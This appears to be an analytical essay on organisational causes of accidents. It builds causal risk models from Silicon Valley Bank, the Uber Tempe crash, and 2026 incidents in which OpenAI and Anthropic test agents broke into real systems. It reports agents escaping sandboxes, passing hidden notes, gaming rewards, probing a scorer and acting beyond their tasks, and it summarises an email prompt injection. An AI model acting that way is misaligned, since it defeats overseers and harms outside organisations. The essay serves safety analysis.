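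Kroll and colleagues use Silicon Valley Bank as their example of "no bad news". The bank's risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Kroll and colleagues see a similar problem at AI companies that send research on harms through their legal and public relations staff.

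These lessons overlap too much to be separate variables. Schedule pressure falls under both incentives and rush cultures, and Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl to illustrate three of the six lessons. An analyst who drew an arrow from each lesson directly to the accident would count some of the same pressure twice. A better diagram would have one arrow from incentives to rushed work and another from rushed work to the barriers it weakens, though Kroll and colleagues object to treating culture as a component with a predictable effect.

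### Lists of technical causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention HFACS as an example from aviation, but their own list has no organisational level. It has three groups of causes:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).
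- Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent receives.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to classify behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

The paper applies the list to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. The scaffolding's failure to filter the instructions was a system factor, and the malicious email in the inbox was a contextual factor. Copilot made a cognitive error, either by failing to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request or by recognising the difference and complying anyway. To find organisational causes, an investigator would also have to learn who tested the filter, how much time they had and who approved the release.

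The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is also limited to technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Analysts record what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, just over half the labels were "potential". Analysts also look up earlier incidents involving similar systems when choosing a cause, so one mistaken guess can influence later ones and make that cause look more common than it is.

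Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later, noting that safe design also depends on organisational processes. Outsiders would have trouble analysing those processes from public reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the records that would help, including oversight structures, approval and escalation procedures, and registers of the risks a company assumed. It also reports that the database hosts several taxonomies but nobody has applied any of them to all its incidents.

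### Six factors across the lists

The table compares how HFACS and the two organisational lists for AI treat six factors. The last column gives examples of signs an auditor could look for, several of which follow from the problems that Barkett, Kroll and their colleagues describe.

| Factor | HFACS | Normalisation of deviance | Unlearned lessons | Observable sign at an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
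| Oversight | Inadequate supervision; operational process | Erosion of independent oversight | Incentives | How often safety reviewers tried to stop a release, and how often managers overruled them |
| Culture | Organisational climate | False assurance from prior success | No bad news | Share of unexpected model behaviours that staff investigated and wrote up |
| Resourcing | Resource management | Production pressure | Permanent rush cultures | Safety staff and days of testing per release |
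| Incentives | Operational process | Production pressure | Incentives | Share of managers' targets that reward releases or growth |
| Information flow | Organisational climate; crew resource management | Structural secrecy | No bad news; poor risk perception | Share of serious test findings that reached the person approving the release in time |
| Contractor control | No category of its own | No mechanism of its own | Kick the can | Share of contractors' test environments that company staff checked before use |

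The categories rarely match one to one. Production pressure, for example, includes both resourcing and incentives, so a company can't tell from a study that identifies it as a cause whether to hire more testers or change its bonuses. The UCLA map has separate factors for group climate and information exchange, but its definition of leadership includes both oversight and resource allocation. To compare a stronger safety board with a larger safety budget, an analyst would have to split leadership into two factors.

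Contractor control has the weakest coverage, although it was important in the Challenger case. The engineers who argued against the launch worked for a contractor, Morton Thiokol, and had to persuade managers at NASA. A company with excellent internal communication can still miss a warning from outside.

### States, arrows and measurements

To turn a list into a model, an analyst has to define the states of each factor, decide which factors affect which, and measure them. For information flow, for example, auditors can check whether the person approving a release heard about each serious test finding before deciding. "Poor communication" is too vague to be a state, because two auditors could easily disagree about it.

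Suppose a company's records show that 10 of last year's 50 serious findings arrived too late. The estimated probability of a late finding is 0.2, though with only 50 cases the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.33. The analyst then draws an arrow from late findings to flawed releases and estimates its strength. If approvers who know about a serious flaw release the model anyway 5 percent of the time, and those who don't know release it 90 percent of the time, the chance that a serious flaw gets through is

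0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22

Halving the share of late findings would reduce this to 0.135, a fall of 39 percent. But if production pressure led approvers to release half the models they know to be flawed, the chance would be 0.58, and halving the late findings would only reduce it to 0.54. The risk model therefore needs another arrow, from production pressure to the approver's decision. Without it, the company could spend a lot on faster reporting that barely reduces the risk.

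The measurement can also mislead. If managers reward teams for having few late findings, staff may describe serious flaws as minor. A company that barely tests its models will have few findings of any kind. The keyword counts from the nuclear plant's reports had a similar bias.

Normalisation of deviance also requires arrows across time, because what a company accepts in one release affects what it accepts in the next. Suppose approvers start by releasing 5 percent of the models they know to be flawed, and that share grows by half with each release. After four more releases, the share is 25 percent and the chance that a serious flaw gets through has risen from 0.22 to 0.38, even though the share of late findings is unchanged.

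## A deployer's weaknesses in the Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while one employee supervised from the driver's seat. Uber built the driving system and operated the cars, so it was both developer and deployer, but most of the organisational weaknesses that investigators found were in how it ran the tests. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

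### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. The driving system first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

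The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Because the system produced false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such emergencies and rely on the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. After the delay, the car could no longer stop in time within the system's braking limit, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. The system instead sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.

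The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react.

### How Uber lost its other barriers

The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled this whenever its self-driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated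 the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. A new tablet had made the recording easier, and the change allowed Uber to run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

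Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of her. On the trip that ended in the crash, she looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car crashed about 23 minutes later.

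Uber's test group had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, filled that role, and so was responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe. The group also lacked a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for setting safety policy, assessing risks, checking that precautions work, and training staff. One result was that Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, while the software they supervised had no provision for jaywalkers.

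The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing weaknesses at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency (the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works). It called all three "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

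An analyst can build a risk model without this ranking of causes by treating both the operator's distraction and the missing video checks as variables and calculating how much the chance of a collision would fall if either were different.

### The findings as a causal graph

The NTSB's findings translate into ten variables:

| Variable | States | Arrows from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety culture | Sound, inadequate | None |
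| Risk assessment | Thorough, inadequate | Safety culture |
| Video checks | Regular, rare | Safety culture |
| Staffing | Two operators, one operator | Risk assessment |
| Factory braking | On, off | Risk assessment |
| System reliability | Errors rare, errors frequent | Risk assessment |
| System response | In time, too late | System reliability |
| Operator's attention | On the road, elsewhere | Staffing, video checks, system reliability |
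| Human intervention | In time, too late | Operator's attention, staffing |
| Collision | Yes, no | System response, factory braking, human intervention |

The graph starts with a pedestrian stepping into the road, so it gives the probability of a collision given that event. To include Arizona's role, an analyst could add state review of test plans as a parent of risk assessment.

Safety culture is a common cause here, because arrows lead from it to all three barriers: the driving system, the factory braking and the human. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as calling the failures of both the driving system and the operator symptoms of an ineffective safety culture.

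The arrow from risk assessment to factory braking is questionable, since Uber had a technical reason for switching the braking off, and a thorough assessment might have led to the same decision. But the assessment should also have covered what would replace the lost barrier and whether it was still safe to remove the second operator.

### What the second operator did

In the graph, staffing has arrows to human intervention and to the operator's attention. The first represents the loss of a second person who could notice a hazard and shout. The second is there because a colleague in the next seat is a reminder to watch the road, and because without one the operator also had to look away occasionally to use the tablet.

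Some invented numbers show why both arrows matter. Suppose that an operator with a colleague is distracted 5 percent of the time, and that the colleague, who is busy taking notes, misses half of all hazards. If a distracted operator always reacts too late, nobody intervenes in

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

of emergencies. An analyst who simply deleted the colleague from the model would get 0.05, twice the original risk. But if an operator who is alone is distracted 20 percent of the time, the true figure is 0.20, eight times the original. Most of the increase comes from the change in the remaining operator's behaviour, which an ordinary event tree leaves out.

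Regular video checks could have offset part of this increase. But Uber removed the colleague while rarely doing these checks, and the NTSB concluded that each weakness made the other worse.

### Why better automation gets less supervision

The arrow from system reliability to the operator's attention means that a more reliable system weakens the human barrier. The NTSB cites research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation in which people were consistently poor at watching for a machine's failures, and worse when failures were rare.

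Suppose a driving system mishandles 1 hazard in 1,000 and its operator misses 5 percent of those errors. Collisions then follow 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 of hazards, or 1 in 20,000. Engineers make the system ten times more reliable, but the operator, who now almost never has to act, misses 30 percent of its errors. Collisions now follow 0.0001 × 0.30 = 0.00003 of hazards, or about 1 in 33,000. This is a 40 percent reduction, compared with the 90 percent reduction there would have been if the operator's miss rate had stayed at 5 percent.

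A deployer that has measured how well people supervise an early version of a system therefore can't rely on that figure for a later version. It has to measure again, for example by staging occasional errors on a closed course and counting how many the operators catch.

### Which tables the record could fill

The best evidence concerns the factory braking. Volvo's simulation suggests that if the driving system and the operator both fail, a collision still happens in 3 of 20 cases (15 percent) with the factory braking on. Even this figure is rough, because Volvo chose the 20 variations to resemble this crash, not as a random sample of the ways people cross roads, and the car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian detection.

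The table for the operator's attention has eight rows. The NTSB's figure of 34 percent for time spent looking down bears on only one of them, the row with one operator, rare checks and a fairly reliable system. The figure comes from one person on one trip, which investigators examined because it ended in a death. It also isn't the probability of missing a hazard, because a half-second glance is mostly harmless. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more.

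The record is too incomplete to measure the effect of Uber's video checks. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so the 18 could have come from 50 checks or 5,000. Most checks followed a report, so even a complete count would overstate how often a typical operator used a phone.

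Uber could have estimated the effect of staffing from its own recordings, because its cameras were running before and after the change to one operator. A random sample of trips from each period would have shown how much more often lone operators looked away, though Uber introduced the tablet at the same time, which might account for some of the difference.

The crash count doesn't help with any of this. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times with one death, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 trips to 1 in 2 million. The NTSB also doesn't separate the trips with one operator from those with two. The tables for safety culture and risk assessment would have to come entirely from expert judgement.

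### Companies that didn't crash

Like the HFACS figures for airline accidents, the NTSB's findings can't show how common the same weaknesses are where nothing went wrong. In the two invented industries below, each with 200 companies, investigators find weak oversight behind all ten crashes:

| Oversight | Crash (both industries) | No crash, industry A | No crash, industry B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
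| Weak | 10 | 170 | 10 |
| Sound | 0 | 20 | 180 |

In industry A, 10 of the 180 companies with weak oversight have a crash, or 5.6 percent, compared with 5 percent of all companies. If oversight made no difference, all ten companies that crashed would still have weak oversight about a third of the time. In industry B, 10 of the 20 companies with weak oversight have a crash, ten times the average rate. An accident investigator sees only the companies that crashed, which in both industries are ten companies with weak oversight.

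Little was known about the other columns for automated cars. The NTSB noted that 62 companies had permits to test in California, but only 16 had sent the federal road-safety regulator a voluntary report on their safety practices, and the regulator published no evaluation of those reports. The NTSB recommended making the reports compulsory and evaluating them. It wanted to prevent unsafe testing, but the evaluations would also give analysts a comparison group.

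Hindsight adds a second bias, because investigators examine a company much more closely after a death. Uber had a drug-testing policy but had never tested this operator. The NTSB found that impairment played no part in the crash, yet it treated the missing tests as a sign of a poor safety culture. That may well be right, but few people check the drug-testing records of a company that hasn't had a crash. Companies that have had crashes would therefore have more documented weaknesses even if every company had the same ones.

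Hindsight also makes the accident seem more likely than it was. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". But a company deciding what to spend on prevention needs to know how often to expect a crash. A crash expected once in 10,000 trips and one expected once in a million would both look inevitable afterwards, but the first justifies a much larger budget.

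These biases affect some arrows more than others. Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's test compared the same situation with and without the factory braking, so their evidence of its effect doesn't depend on what happened at other companies. For the arrows from oversight to behaviour, the analyst needs data from ordinary trips. Long glances away from the road are common enough that the analyst can compare their frequency at companies with strict and lax supervision.

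### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed nearly every variable in the graph:

- It put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.
- A new camera sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority.
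- The driving system no longer waited a second before braking, kept track of an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for jaywalkers.
- A separate safety department, led by people with long experience in the field, took over training and operational safety. Uber expected a full safety management system to take four to five years.

Uber also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In its simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The changes were sensible, and several restored barriers that are useful whatever the estimate of safety culture. But because Uber made them together and drove much less, nobody could tell from its later crash record which ones worked.

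The attention camera can also fail as a barrier. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports on two crashes of Ford cars whose private owners were using the company's hands-free driving system. The NTSB found that the drivers relied too much on the automation and that Ford's monitoring let glances away from the road go undetected.

A more recent case involved remote human supervision. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Because the assistant was answering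 a direct question, the likely parents of the error are the assistant's training, workload and view of the scene. Boredom is a less obvious candidate. The NTSB's preliminary findings, as Land Line reports them, cover none of these factors and include no organisational causes. Reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses continued after the company changed its software, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating whether the change was effective.

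## Unheeded warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes and given them ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack.

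OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, covers both the attack and the warnings before it. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own findings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their agreed scope excluded the events in May and OpenAI's handling of the incident, so nearly all the documented facts about the warnings come from OpenAI.

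### Late May: a sighting and some emails

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from an internal package server that was directly connected. They exploited flaws in the server's software to send requests through it. They also used the server to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately.

This started during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

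OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told, so it isn't clear whether anyone who saw the activity had the authority to stop the training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes knowledge of the activity to the company, but the available evidence shows only that one team knew.

Top executives did receive a more general warning, according to a New York Times article of 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the article's opening. Months before the attack, two employees warned by email that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from unnamed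 employees. If the account is right, people with the power to stop the tests had a warning and put the schedule first, though the reported emails weren't about the notes on the server.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

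OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasons. Perhaps they were looking for outside attackers and relaxed when they traced the scan to a hacking test. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

It is also hard to judge the decision without knowing how often similar alerts came to nothing. Stopping a run is worthwhile if

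p × L > C

where p is the probability that the run leads to a breach, L is the loss from a breach and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach costs $20 million and a stop costs $50,000. The responders should then stop any run with more than a 0.25 percent chance of causing a breach. If only 1 in 1,000 such alerts came before a breach, letting the run continue would be defensible, but at 1 in 100 it would be a clear mistake. The message board and the route to other systems made this alert more serious than an ordinary scan, so the responders had good reason to use a higher probability.

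### The restart of 7 July

The agents' activity overloaded the package server on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had administrator control of it. This time OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route they had used and rebuilt the server. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The leaders handling this incident had the clearest authority to keep the tests switched off, but according to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's responders had seen the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

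They fixed the flaw they knew about, but the agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. A hypothetical example shows why the repair achieved so little. Suppose the server has five exploitable flaws and the agents have a 50 percent chance of finding each one within a week. Their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent. Fixing one flaw lowers this only to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent.

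The same problem affects outside researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller's claim in September that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by catching its agents' earlier activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports his evidence that agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and began probing the site on 13 May, apparently without breaking in. His claim is plausible if OpenAI would have responded by stopping the runs. If it had only closed the hole, as it did in July, the agents would probably have found another.

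### From disclosure to recognition

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual use of credentials. On 20 July, responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

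The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its part in the breach, unless Hugging Face had traced the breach to OpenAI first.

### What the training rewarded

OpenAI's investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

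This kind of probing became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main attacking model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, also increased. OpenAI concludes that the rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. Confirming this would require training a comparable model without those rewards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

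Impossible tasks also played a part. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of these tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents also spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board.

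Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already figured out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained those answers properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

### Causes and arrows

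The table sorts the main causes by kind and gives the arrows between them:

| Variable | Kind | Arrows from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release pressure | Latent weakness | None |
| Escalation rules | Latent weakness | None |
| Monitoring of tests | Latent weakness | Release pressure |
| Impossible tasks | Technical fault | None |
| Flaws in the package server | Technical fault | None |
| Response to the May sighting | Decision | Release pressure, escalation rules |
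| Rewards for exploitation | Technical fault | Impossible tasks, server flaws, response to the May sighting |
| Tendency to exploit and to cooperate without permission | Model behaviour | Rewards for exploitation |
| Response to the June and July alerts | Decision | Release pressure, escalation rules, monitoring of tests |
| Breach | Outcome | Impossible tasks, server flaws, model's tendency, response to the June and July alerts |

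The arrow from the May sighting to the training rewards matters because the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. Leaving the hole open in May may therefore have made the model itself more dangerous, as well as giving it a way out. An event tree that treats the model's behaviour as fixed would leave out this effect.

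Release pressure is a common cause of the two responses, so warnings can fail together, as barriers do under the same weak oversight. Suppose pressure is high half the time, and a warning leads to a stop with probability 0.1 under high pressure and 0.9 otherwise. All three warnings (the May sighting, the employees' emails and the June alert) then fail 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if they were independent.

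The arrow from pressure to the executives' reply is based on the emails that the New York Times described. The arrows from pressure to the May sighting and the June alert are conjecture, because nobody has published the reasoning of the people involved.

### Organisational failure or alignment failure?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its explanation with four kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend: cheating for rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. OpenAI then says it failed to extend its product safeguards to these tests, and acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

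Marcus blames OpenAI's management and wants the board to replace it, whereas *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI treats a deep problem with its models as a mostly ordinary one. It also criticises OpenAI's technical report for omitting the reasoning of both the agents and the employees.

There is good evidence for calling the breach an alignment failure. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused, so the behaviour was not an inevitable result of the test. The case for calling it an organisational failure is that OpenAI had several chances to stop in the weeks between the first sighting and the breach. OpenAI also found afterwards that using the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

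Both failures can be necessary for the same accident. If the probability that agents attempt an attack is 0.5, and the probability that nobody stops an attempt is 0.4, the chance of a breach is 0.2. Halving either probability halves the risk, and reducing either to zero removes it, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent.

Organisational failure better explains why this breach happened when it did, because OpenAI had enough information to stop the tests, but it was spread among people who didn't act on it together. Even so, a better organisation would not make misaligned models safe. Once the agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's system, they took less than 13 hours to gain control across several clusters of its machines, so a company with models this fast can't count on weeks of warning next time.

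### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes to most of the variables in the graph:

| Change | Variable |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring of tests |
| Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Response to alerts |
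| Clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams respond, and who can stop or restart a run | Escalation rules |
| Stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls | Effect of server flaws |
| Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Rewards for exploitation |
| Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | Model's tendency |

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic as a guide to other incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch this behaviour after studying it. An alert is also only half of what is needed, as 27 June showed:

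P(stop) = P(alert) × P(stop | alert)

If the chance of an alert and the chance of a stop after an alert both start at 0.3, the overall chance of a stop is 0.09. Raising the chance of an alert to 0.9 increases this only to 0.27. If the new pause rule also raises the chance of a stop after an alert to 0.9, the overall chance of a stop is 0.81.

The events of 19 July show roughly what the 30-minute rule could achieve. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets and took control of a host machine. A pause within an hour would have come before both. The rule's weak point is the definition of a false alert. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the scan to one of OpenAI's own tests, and someone could mistake that for a reason to carry on. OpenAI should therefore state that an alert can be real even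 when the attacker is its own model.

None of the changes in the table directly reduces release pressure. OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release, and it says it will slow the development of new capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up. A better test of that commitment will be whether OpenAI slows down when a rival is about to release a model.

The changes also depend on employees speaking up, since the earliest warnings came from people. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October, two of whom had worked on the investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact and says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and it has not linked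 the dismissals to METR or the incident. The three wrote in a joint letter that such dismissals make colleagues afraid to speak up. If they are right, then whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, it could lose warnings that no automatic monitor would replace.

Outside investigators could provide another check, but OpenAI set the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation and could remove non-public information from their report. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted a neutral body with access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. The Tempe investigation shows the advantage of such a body, because the NTSB could examine Uber's supervision of its operators as well as the car's software.

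### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review of old runs uncovered more intrusions. One agent, whose task was to research medical spending, had broken into an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament:

- The agent got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient-level records.
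- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later.
- OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, after another 29 days. It wrote to an email address for tip-offs from the public.
- The agency's staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days from the original message to reach the Prime Minister's office.

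Better monitoring might have shortened the 54 days, but the 29-day delay came after OpenAI knew. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

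According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. An estimate of the frequency of such incidents made in July, when Hugging Face was the only well-known victim, would have been far too low. The current count is also a minimum, because it includes only incidents that OpenAI's monitors can recognise in the records it has searched.

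The Australian government is considering a legal duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI supports. Like the American reporting law passed after the Firestone tyre failures, the duty would make information sharing depend less on one company's judgement. It would help only if the reports went to someone who was expecting them. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

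## A small network for Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems while it was testing how well they could hack. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, all involving test environments built by Irregular, an outside contractor.

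The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, though neither company's account explains what each had understood about the set-up.

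Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September, which brought the number of harmful runs to seven:

| Model | Runs | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and reached a database of customer records |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and used a password leaked by one of the 15 machines that ran it to enter a security company's database |
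| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that it was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Tried eight times to abandon a task it had accidentally made impossible, then broke into an outsider's machine |

The earliest of the first three incidents Anthropic found happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three by the next day. The search missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic found only after assembling more transcripts for METR in August, about seven months after it happened.

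US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

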